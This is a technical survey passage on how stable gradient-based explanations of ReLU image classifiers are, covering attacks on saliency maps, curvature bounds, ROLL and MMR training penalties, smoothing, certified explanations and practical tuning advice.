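For example, in the three-unit network, the score difference at (1, 0.5) is 0.6 and its gradient is (0, 4), so a gradient explanation attributes the prediction entirely to x₂. At (1.31, 0.49), the score difference is still 0.6, but the third unit is off and the gradient is (1, 1), which makes the two inputs look equally important.

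### Attacks on explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that image classifiers have the same weakness. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small pretrained network, classified correctly, and changed every pixel's value at random by 8 grey levels up or down. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important in the original explanation stayed in the top 1,000. This held for simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network.

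Deliberate attacks damaged the explanations far more than random noise did. Each attack changed the image in 300 small steps, chosen to alter the explanation as much as possible, then kept the most altered image that still had its original label. One version made the most important pixels less important, another moved the explanation's centre of mass, and a third concentrated importance in a chosen area. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the explanation to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three explanation methods to attack.

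Ghorbani and colleagues attribute unstable explanations to the combination of high dimensionality and nonlinearity. They consider a model that applies a single smooth nonlinearity to w·x. The strongest attack within an ℓ∞ radius of ε produces a relative change in each feature's importance proportional to ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. If w has an ℓ2 norm of 1, its ℓ1 norm can be as large as √D for D inputs. But every feature's importance changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Changing the ranking requires at least two units with different gradients.

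Protecting a network's predictions against perturbations does not necessarily protect its explanations, because the input direction that most changes a prediction can differ from the one that most changes its explanation. The two directions are the same in the single-nonlinearity model, but Ghorbani et al. found that they can be nearly perpendicular in deeper networks.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the explanation match a picture of their choice. They searched for a perturbed image x′ that minimized

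‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, t is the target picture, g is the network's output and γ sets how strongly to preserve that output. They gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a cat, and turned another explanation into the words "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10.

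A ReLU network's second derivatives can't guide a search, so both teams replaced each ReLU with softplus to compute the search steps, then tested the final image on the original ReLU network.

### A bound from curvature

The "geometry" in the title of Dombrowski's paper refers to the shape of the surface on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so the explanation can change quickly only where the surface bends sharply. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. In the three-unit network, the line of constant score through (1, 0.5) runs horizontally to (1.3, 0.5) and then turns by 45 degrees.

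The theorem covers softplus networks, with the activation log(1 + e^(βt))/β. A large β makes it nearly a ReLU, and a small β rounds off the corner. Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to unit length. For two nearby inputs on the same surface,

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |κ| · d(x, x′) ≤ βC · d(x, x′)

Here κ is the surface's strongest curvature near x, d is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the inputs, and C depends on the weights. The gradient must also stay above some minimum length.

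Lowering β tightens the bound. As β increases, the bound grows to infinity, so it sets no limit for a ReLU network. The path along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so images that look identical may be far apart when distance is measured along the surface.

### ROLL on Caltech-256

Lee and colleagues used Caltech-256 to test ROLL on realistic photographs. They took an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further with and without ROLL. They set aside 15 photographs per class for testing and measured gradients on a random 1,024 of them.

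For each photograph, Lee and colleagues took the gradient of the correct class's score and measured how much it changed within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/256. They summed the absolute differences over all 268,203 inputs. The table gives the average change over random points within that radius and the largest change a search found.

| Photograph's rank by gradient change | Average, plain | Average, ROLL | Worst found, plain | Worst found, ROLL |
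|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 584 | 541 | 841 | 780 |
| Median | 777 | 732 | 1,118 | 1,047 |
| 75th percentile | 1,042 | 949 | 1,478 | 1,368 |
| Largest | 3,667 | 2,652 | 5,474 | 3,883 |

ROLL reduced the median worst change by about 6%. It reduced the largest worst change by 29%, but that comparison uses a single photograph, of a rainbow, which had the largest worst change in both networks. Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.8% with ROLL and 80.7% without.

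The explanations usually changed without the predictions changing. The images with the most altered gradients got a new label in only 40 of 1,024 cases with ROLL and 42 without it.

#### Why the worst case is only a lower bound

The genetic algorithm that Lee and colleagues used only compares gradients at different points, so it needs no second derivatives. It starts with 4,800 random points in the ball. In each of 30 rounds, it keeps the quarter with the largest gradient changes and replaces the rest with random mixtures of two survivors. It then moves back any point that has left the ball or the valid range of pixel values.

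The true maximum could be much larger than the largest change the algorithm finds. The algorithm mixes 4,800 starting points, so it can explore at most 4,799 independent directions out of 268,203, apart from small corrections that bring points back into range. The median worst change was only about 1.4 times the median average change, whereas Ghorbani's attacks did much better than random noise. Replacing ReLU with softplus would probably allow a stronger search. Without a stronger search, we can't rule out that the algorithm was just worse at finding large changes on the ROLL network.

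Another problem is that the measure isn't divided by the size of the original gradient, and ROLL penalizes large gradients throughout the network. If ROLL made every gradient 6% smaller, the table could show the same median improvement with no change in the relative importance of any pixel. Lee and colleagues also couldn't measure region margins at this scale, so they don't show whether larger regions caused the improvement. The experiment is weak evidence that ROLL makes explanations of photographs more stable.

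### Smoothing the explanation or the network

The curvature bound suggests a remedy that needs no training. Dombrowski and colleagues use the ReLU network for the prediction but replace ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, to compute the explanation. This brought manipulated explanations closer to the originals. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanation were also much less successful.

Softplus smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but typically takes 10 to 50 of each. Dombrowski's team proved that, for a network with one unit, softplus smoothing equals SmoothGrad with unlimited samples from a particular noise distribution.

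Smoothing makes explanations more stable by computing them from a slightly different network. In the three-unit example, replacing only the third ReLU with softplus at β = 1 gives gradients of about (0.43, 2.72) at (1, 0.5) and (0.51, 2.47) at (1.31, 0.49). These are close to each other, but the network that made the prediction has gradients of (0, 4) and (1, 1) at the same points.

#### Training for steadier explanations

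Changing the network itself avoids this mismatch. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) tried weight decay (a penalty on large weights), training with softplus, and a penalty on the Hessian. They estimated the Hessian's size by multiplying the gradient by a random vector and back-propagating once from the result. This estimate also requires softplus.

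The table shows results for one small convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average correlation between the explanation of a test image and the explanation of the same image with random noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Activation | Weight decay | Hessian penalty | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 85.75% | 0.32 |
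| ReLU | 0.0005 | 0 | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| ReLU | 0.005 | 0 | 86.10% | 0.62 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 0 | 85.61% | 0.34 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0 | 0 | 85.60% | 0.61 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 85.74% | 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 85.56% | 0.84 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 10⁻³ | 82.40% | 0.94 |

Compared with the plain ReLU network, the Hessian penalty more than doubled the correlation at almost the same accuracy. But the plain network is a poor baseline, because moderate weight decay raised accuracy by nearly three points and also made explanations more stable. Strong weight decay nearly doubled the correlation without replacing the ReLUs. Tests of ROLL or MMR for this purpose should therefore include a comparison network with well-tuned weight decay.

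Correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient, so smaller gradients alone can't explain these gains. But the perturbations were random, so the results don't show how well the networks would resist a deliberate attack on their explanations.

Dombrowski and colleagues also derived a bound for ReLU networks. Suppose an input moves along a path that has K kinks and keeps the output constant. If P is the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, the squared change in the gradient is at most K·P². Weight decay lowers P and therefore the bound. But no gradient in the network can be longer than P, so two gradients can never differ by more than 2P. With four or more kinks, their bound is no tighter than this simpler one. Their bound also limits only the absolute change, so it doesn't explain the higher correlations.

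#### Curvature relative to the gradient

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* bounds changes in the loss's gradient using its normalized curvature C, the ratio of Hessian size to gradient size. If C stays below some maximum throughout the neighbourhood, moving the input by an ℓ2 distance r changes the gradient, relative to its original size, by at most

rC · exp(rC)

where C now stands for that maximum. The paper's low-curvature networks (LCNNs) use a version of softplus shifted to pass through zero, with a β that each layer learns and a penalty that keeps β small. They also limit how far each layer can stretch its input.

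The table compares 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The standard network uses softplus with β = 1,000, which is nearly a ReLU but has second derivatives. The attack radius is 0.1 in ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Gradient size | Normalized curvature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 100 |
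| Softplus + weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 100 |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 270 |
| LCNN + gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 500 |

Softplus with weight decay, the method from Dombrowski et al., lowered curvature as much as the LCNN did and added no training time. Adding a gradient penalty to the LCNN lowered curvature much further. Under random noise, the gradients of the LCNN with the penalty were about ten times as stable as the standard network's.

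The table also shows that a network can have much steadier explanations and remain almost as vulnerable to attack. Softplus with weight decay and the plain LCNN both cut curvature by about three quarters, but they raised accuracy under attack by only 0.5 and 2.2 points. The gradient penalty halved the size of the gradient and raised accuracy under attack by more than 23 points. Lower curvature helped a little more once the gradients were small.

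These are all softplus networks, so none of them has linear regions. The results suggest that, when a ReLU network isn't needed, using softplus is an easier way to get stable explanations than pushing activation boundaries away.

### Guarantees for explanations

For a ReLU network, the region margin already guarantees that the explanation won't change within that distance of the input. For their speaker-identification data, Lee and colleagues also computed how far each channel at each time step could move on its own, up or down, before the derivatives might change. These intervals were consistently wider with ROLL in the recordings they plotted. But these guarantees end at the first activation boundary, which is very close to the data even in the ROLL networks.

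Stable ReLUs could extend such guarantees across several regions. With k unstable units, the gradient can take at most 2ᵏ values within the allowed radius. In the three-unit network, only the third unit can switch within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 around (1, 0.5), so the gradient of the score difference at every point in that ball is either (0, 4) or (1, 1). Listing every possible gradient would be impractical with the hundred or so unstable units in Xiao's MNIST network, but a verifier might still bound each derivative.

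Most recent certificates instead use randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output or explanation over many noisy copies of the input. This limits how quickly the average can change as the input changes. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this method to individual pixels. It describes earlier certificates that guarantee a minimum overlap between the most important pixels before and after a perturbation, and others that bound how much the ranking or the explanation can change. It also notes that training penalties can make explanations steadier in experiments but don't provide such guarantees.

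A smoothing certificate can cover much larger perturbations than a region margin, but it applies to the averaged explanation, not the network's own gradient. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls the literature on certified explanations "still emergent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes gradient explanations as intrinsically fragile and randomized smoothing as a partial answer, and it lists tight bounds as an open problem.

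### Why a cleaner picture is weak evidence

Training with MMR may also make gradient images look cleaner. Croce and colleagues saw sparse filters in their MMR networks. Weights of zero pass no gradient back, so sparse filters tend to leave more of the gradient image blank. This isn't guaranteed, because the image sums contributions from many filters, and one filter may fill the gaps left by another.

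A sparse gradient image is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily more stable or accurate. The gradient can also be sparse because the network ignores useful pixels, or because most of its hidden units are off, even if many of them would switch on after a tiny change to the input.

The processing behind these images also hides differences. Lee and colleagues sum the three colour channels, take absolute values, divide by the 99th percentile and cap the result at 1, which removes the sign and overall size of the gradient. Positive and negative derivatives in different colour channels can also cancel, leaving a pixel dark.

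Dombrowski and colleagues describe tests in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights or its training labels and checked whether the explanations changed. Some explanations looked good but were insensitive to the randomization. An explanation that ignores the weights would pass many stability tests.

In the CIFAR-10 tests with random noise, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance backwards by fixed rules, had a correlation of 0.91 on the plain ReLU network, compared with 0.32 for the gradient. But many methods of this kind fail Adebayo's tests, so there is reason to be cautious about the explanation methods that appear most stable.

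### Stable explanations that still mislead

Ghorbani's team attributes unstable gradients to the network, not the explanation method. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change at both the original image and the perturbed one, but that effect differs between the two images. Enlarging the linear regions addresses this problem because the same exact formula then applies to more of the surrounding inputs.

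The formula describes only how the score would respond to changes small enough to stay in the region. A doctor looking at a scan may want to know whether the network would have reached the same diagnosis without a particular shadow. Removing the shadow would usually take the image across many regions, and the gradient in the first one may have little to do with the result. The problem is worse in a large flat region, where the gradient is zero everywhere. The explanation is then perfectly stable but gives every pixel no importance, even if changing one pixel enough to move slightly beyond the region would reverse the prediction.

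Gradients can also mislead in a network that is linear everywhere. Suppose two inputs are always equal in real data. The functions x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ then agree on every real example, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Each function has a single linear region, so perturbing the input never changes its gradient. The data give no reason to prefer one of these gradients over the others as an explanation.

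*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows how an attacker can exploit this freedom. If real data lie on a surface inside the input space, a function's derivatives perpendicular to that surface can take any values without affecting its outputs on the data. Whoever trains a model can therefore choose much of its explanation. A lender could use this to hide a credit model's reliance on a discriminatory feature. Larger linear regions don't prevent this, because the manipulation is in the weights and the false explanation can be as stable as a true one.

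The choice of which output to explain also matters. Adding 10x₁ to every class score changes the gradient of each score but not the class probabilities. For this reason, *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* studies the gradient of the loss. The difference between two class scores is also unaffected, and unlike the loss, it is affine within a linear region, so it is a better choice for testing ROLL or MMR. The Caltech-256 experiment used the score of a single class, so part of the change it measured may have been irrelevant to the predictions.

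Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the image and observing how the network responds. Pixel flipping replaces pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how quickly the class score falls. If ROLL made an explanation steadier but the score fell more slowly than in the plain network, the explanation would be worse at identifying the pixels that matter. The altered images can look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to that difference instead of the missing pixels. Sara Hooker and colleagues therefore retrain the network on altered images before measuring the effect.

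## Accuracy, tuning and signs of failed training

Enlarging linear regions can make a network less accurate on unperturbed inputs. The table gives the clean errors of convolutional networks. The first five rows come from Croce and colleagues, with ℓ∞ distances wherever the method needs a norm. Croce's team trained most of these networks but took the Wong and Kolter networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 from earlier work by Wong's team. The last row comes from Croce and Hein, whose own ordinary networks had slightly lower errors than those in the first row (23.29% on CIFAR-10, for example).

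| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 9.50% | 7.11% | 24.63% |
| Adversarial | 0.82% | 11.54% | 6.84% | 27.04% |
| MMR | 1.65% | 14.52% | 13.31% | 34.61% |
| MMR + adversarial | 1.19% | 14.50% | 14.88% | 35.38% |
| Wong and Kolter | 1.26% | 21.73% | 15.56% | 38.91% |
| MMR-Universal | 3.04% | 18.57% | 15.98% | 46.96% |

MMR raised the clean error on every dataset, by between 0.74 percentage points (on MNIST) and about 10 (on CIFAR-10). Adversarial training alone raised it much less, and on two datasets slightly lowered it. But Wong and Kolter's certified training, which has no term for region size, raised the error more than MMR did on every dataset except MNIST. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from making small networks provably robust, whatever the method.

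MMR-Universal has the hardest target because it has to protect each image in several norms at once. On CIFAR-10, it misclassifies almost half of the clean images. Adversarial training on three norms also has a high clean error on this dataset, at 35.41%.

The share of the increase in clean error that comes from MMR's region term is harder to determine. Full MMR gave a higher clean error than its decision term alone in five of six networks, by 0.39 to 1.41 points, and a lower one in the sixth. Croce and colleagues picked these networks to have similar errors, so the differences probably understate the region term's effect.

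### Why ROLL looks cheaper

On MNIST, ROLL matched the plain network's 98% accuracy at its milder setting and was one point lower at its stronger setting. On Caltech-256, the two networks' top predictions were equally accurate, and the correct class was among the top five predictions for 94.1% of photographs with ROLL and 93.4% with the plain network.

These results don't show that ROLL reduces accuracy less than MMR does. Lee and colleagues fixed the accuracy first and then looked for the largest margin, whereas the MMR networks in the table had to be robust at a fixed radius. The ROLL accuracies on MNIST are also rounded to whole percentages, so a loss as large as MMR's 0.74 points might not show. The two penalties also targeted very different distances. On MNIST, MMR's thresholds were at least 0.15 in ℓ∞, while the typical ROLL margin was at most about 0.006.

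A fairer comparison uses a second set of MMR networks, which Croce and colleagues trained in ℓ2 and chose because their clean errors were close to those of ordinarily trained networks. The certified radius here is the average over 1,000 test images.

| Dataset (convolutional networks) | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, MMR | Certified radius, ordinary | Certified radius, MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
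| MNIST | 0.97% | 1.17% | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Traffic signs | 6.73% | 7.40% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.86% | 10.30% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.98% | 41.86% | 0.02 | 0.16 |

On three datasets, MMR raised the error by less than 1.5 percentage points, although it also brought little benefit on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the error rose by 16 points despite an attempt to limit the increase. Wong and Kolter's training did no better, with an error of 41.52% and the same certified radius. In a network with a single hidden layer trained on traffic signs, MMR cut the clean error from 12.24% to 11.15% and doubled the certified radius.

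By this measure, MMR does at least as well as ROLL on MNIST. An MMR network with ten hidden layers had a clean error of 1.87%, compared with 1.81% for ordinary training, and the guarantee from each image's own region averaged 0.31. The stronger ROLL network had an error of about 3% and a median region margin of 0.03. The tenfold gap is probably only partly explained by comparing an average with a median, by the networks' different shapes, and by the MMR figure being perhaps 20% higher because it accounts for pixel limits.

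### Why accuracy can fall

All the inputs in a region share one affine formula, which can separate classes only with flat boundaries. Suppose that three training points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2 and belong to classes A, B and A. No single affine score is right for all three, because it would have to rise from the first point to the second and then fall. One activation boundary is enough to fix this. Let the network predict class B when

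6x − 1 − 8 · max(0, x − 0.5)

is positive. The score is −1, 1 and −1 at the three points, and the smallest region margin is 0.5.

With a threshold of 0.4, the region penalty for this network is zero. With a threshold of 0.6, any boundary between neighbouring points incurs a penalty, because the points are only 1 apart. Training then either leaves some penalty or moves the boundary past the data, which makes the classifier linear across the data and misclassifies a point. Whether larger regions hurt accuracy therefore depends on how the threshold compares with the gaps between points that need different formulas.

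This may have happened in the less accurate ROLL network, where Lee and colleagues found regions that contained both a 1 and a 7. Their region counts imply that 1,478 to 2,954 of the 10,000 test images shared a region in that network, compared with 15 to 28 in the more accurate one. The network can still classify a 1 and a 7 in the same region correctly, but the boundary between them can't bend within that region to fit an oddly slanted 7.

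The counts don't prove that shared regions caused the one-point drop in accuracy. Comparing the error on images that share a region with the error on the other images could test this.

The gaps between images are probably not the main limit for MMR on MNIST. Images of two different digits usually have at least one pixel that is black in one and white in the other. Their ℓ∞ distance is then 1, well above the 0.3 needed to keep balls of radius 0.15 around them from overlapping.

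The shape of the boundaries is a tighter constraint. A first-layer unit's boundary is a hyperplane across the whole input space, so it has to miss the balls around tens of thousands of training images. The easiest way is to stay outside the data, but then the unit is either on for every image or off for all of them, and it no longer helps the network bend its decision boundaries. By this argument, networks with more units might lose less accuracy, but the MMR experiments used only small networks.

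### How many regions does a task need near its data?

Local complexity, the measure of boundary density from Patel and Montúfar, is a natural place to look for an answer. It adds up, over all hidden units, the average of

‖∇z‖₂ · ρ(z)

where z is the unit's pre-activation and ρ is the bell-shaped density of the random noise added to its bias. The average runs over the data and the noise and, as noted earlier, leaves out units with no active path to the output. Pushing boundaries away from the data should usually lower local complexity.

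Patel and Montúfar connect this measure to local rank, the number of independent input directions that a layer responds to near an input. They give an upper bound, in terms of local complexity, on the number of directions that produce a strong response. This might suggest that a network with few nearby boundaries must be insensitive to much of its input, which would make it perform worse on a task that depends on many features at once.

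However, the bound includes a correction term that grows with the size of the pre-activations, and penalties such as MMR can make those large. For example, a network whose biases are so high that every unit stays on has almost no local complexity, but as a linear function it can still respond to every input direction. The theory therefore sets no minimum number of regions for a task. It also does not show that fewer regions help a network do well on new data. Patel and Montúfar expect this but leave a proof to future work.

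Their experiments suggest that a network may use many boundaries to fit its data and then be able to do without some of them. They trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity and the average gradient dropped while adversarial robustness rose. In a second experiment, where the network learned a map between two sets of Gaussian variables, local complexity and local rank fell together near the end of training. Results on other datasets were messier. Networks with stronger weight decay tended to have lower local complexity.

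### Region seeding: pulling boundaries in

*Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) proposes a penalty that does the opposite of MMR and ROLL. It pulls activation boundaries towards the data early in training to give the network more affine pieces. For each layer, the penalty is the ℓ2 norm of the pre-activations divided by the number of units, averaged over a batch of images. The earliest layers get the most weight, and the penalty fades linearly to zero by the end of training.

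Two theorems motivate the method. The first is that, under mild conditions, each additional boundary that cuts through a small neighbourhood of a data point adds at least one region there. For instance, three such boundaries in the plane create between four and seven regions. The second, essentially the margin formula in reverse, is that a boundary must cut through the neighbourhood if the pre-activation divided by the gradient's length is small enough.

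However, the penalty uses only the pre-activation, so training could lower it by shrinking a unit's weights and bias together, which doesn't move the unit's boundary. Wei and colleagues therefore measured the distances from the data to the boundaries in a small network and found that the boundaries had moved closer.

Their small experiments used two inputs, so they could count every region exactly. They trained two networks, one with five layers of 32 units and one with residual connections, to sort 500 points in a square into two classes. Seeding increased the number of regions, made the classification loss fall faster and gave higher test accuracy during most of training. This held with and without batch normalization, and on two other toy datasets.

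On ImageNet, seeding raised accuracy in the early epochs for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Final accuracy was about the same as without seeding, or slightly higher. Wei and colleagues could not count regions at this scale. There is reason to doubt that extra regions explain the early gains, because the transformer improved in the same way despite having smooth activations and no linear regions.

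The second reason is that the penalty seems far too small. If a typical pre-activation in ResNet-18 has a size of about 1, the published formula and settings give a total penalty of about 0.0001 at the start of training, while the classification loss starts near 6.9. Unless the code scales the penalty differently, it seems unlikely to move many boundaries.

#### Do the two aims conflict?

ROLL's hinge and region seeding oppose each other when applied at the same time, because the hinge pushes pre-activations away from zero until they reach a size of 1, while seeding pushes them back towards zero. Wei and colleagues found that final accuracy suffered when they kept the seeding penalty at full strength throughout training. They conclude that holding pre-activations near zero for that long conflicts with classification.

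The two penalties might still work in sequence, with seeding at the start and a region-enlarging penalty later. This is plausible because local complexity drops late in training. But the toy networks trained with seeding still had more regions than their baselines at the final epoch, when the seeding penalty had faded to zero, so a later penalty would have to undo part of that increase.

Wei and colleagues measured accuracy and region counts but not robustness, so their results aren't enough to answer the question. A direct test would train one network with neither penalty, two with one penalty each, and a fourth with seeding followed by MMR. It would then compare their clean errors and region margins on held-out images.

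### Choosing the settings

Croce and colleagues searched for the penalty weight λ and the two thresholds, one for regions and one for decisions, separately for each dataset and architecture. The best values for the two thresholds were equal, at 1.5 to 2 times the radius at which they measured robust error. That is 0.15 to 0.2 for a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, and 3/255 to 4/255 for a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Aiming beyond the radius makes sense because many inputs fall short of the threshold.

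The following procedure combines their schedule with the selection rule that Lee and colleagues used for ROLL:

1. Train an ordinary network and record its clean error and region margins on validation images.
2. Set both thresholds to 1.5 times the target radius, and try 2 times as well.
3. Penalize the nearest 10% of activation boundaries at first, and lower this share steadily to 2% by the last epoch. In the MNIST convolutional network, with about 4,800 hidden units, the number falls from 480 to 96.
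4. Start the penalty at a tenth of its full weight and raise it to λ over the first ten epochs. Croce's schedule had 100 epochs in total.
5. Divide the learning rate by ten for the last ten epochs.
6. Repeat with several values of λ. Decide how much accuracy to give up, and among the networks that meet this limit, keep the one with the largest median margin on validation images.

The accuracy limit in the last step is essential because a search for the largest margin alone would favour a network that is linear everywhere, which has no activation boundaries near the data. If the goal is a certificate, the share of validation images that a verifier can certify is a better criterion than the region margin.

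A full search is too slow for large photographs, so Lee and colleagues tuned one setting at a time on Caltech-256. They fixed C, the weight on ROLL's hinge, at 8 and raised λ tenfold at a time from 10⁻⁶ until validation accuracy clearly suffered. They kept the largest acceptable λ, 0.001, then tried to raise C but could not go above 8.

A fair comparison would tune the ordinary network separately. The MNIST experiments tried 180 combinations of settings for ROLL, while the ordinary network used the same training procedure without the penalty. Weight decay can also reduce the density of boundaries near the data, so the baseline should include several strengths of it.

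### Recognizing a failed run

When optimization is unstable, the loss jumps suddenly or the network gets worse with further training. Croce and colleagues adopted the schedules in steps 3 and 4 because both made training with MMR more stable. They still had problems training one ℓ2 network on MNIST, which combined MMR with adversarial training, and reported its results from epoch 50 instead of epoch 100. For ℓ2 training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used learning rates 10 to 20 times lower than their default. When training is unstable, the first things to try are a lower learning rate and a slower increase in the penalty.

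A penalty can also be so strong that it reduces the robustness it is meant to increase. On MNIST, as noted earlier, this happened when λ rose from 2 to 3. Misclassified images count as robust errors too, so larger margins can't make up for a steep rise in clean error. The warning sign is a region margin that keeps growing while the share of certified validation images falls, which can't be seen by tracking the margin alone.

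Recording how often each unit is on across the training images identifies the units that never switch. A unit at 0% or 100% places no boundary between any of these images. Some of these units are harmless, and Xiao's team deliberately replaced units that rarely switched. But if their number grows with λ and both training and test error rise, the network is turning into a linear classifier. If a linear classifier trained on the same data has an error close to the network's, the penalty has removed most of the useful boundaries.

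Units that are always off are a more serious problem than units that are always on, because they are unlikely to recover. A unit that is off for every training image gets no gradient from the classification loss, and none from MMR's hinge once its boundary is past the threshold. A unit that is always on still gets a gradient from the classification loss, so it can start switching again.

Finally, margins can grow around training points but not around new ones, because the penalty acts only at the training points. In the three-point example, the boundary is 0.5 away from the nearest training points, but a test point at 0.45 would have a margin of only 0.05. A growing gap between the median margins on training and validation images is a sign of this problem.

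Lee and colleagues measured ROLL's gains on MNIST on test images, so those gains were not limited to the training points. The risk of enlarging regions only around training points is probably greater when a penalty uses exact distances. In the toy experiment described earlier, such a penalty enlarged regions away from the training points less than ROLL did. Data augmentation may also reduce the risk by applying the penalty to more inputs. Croce and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on randomly cropped and mirrored images.
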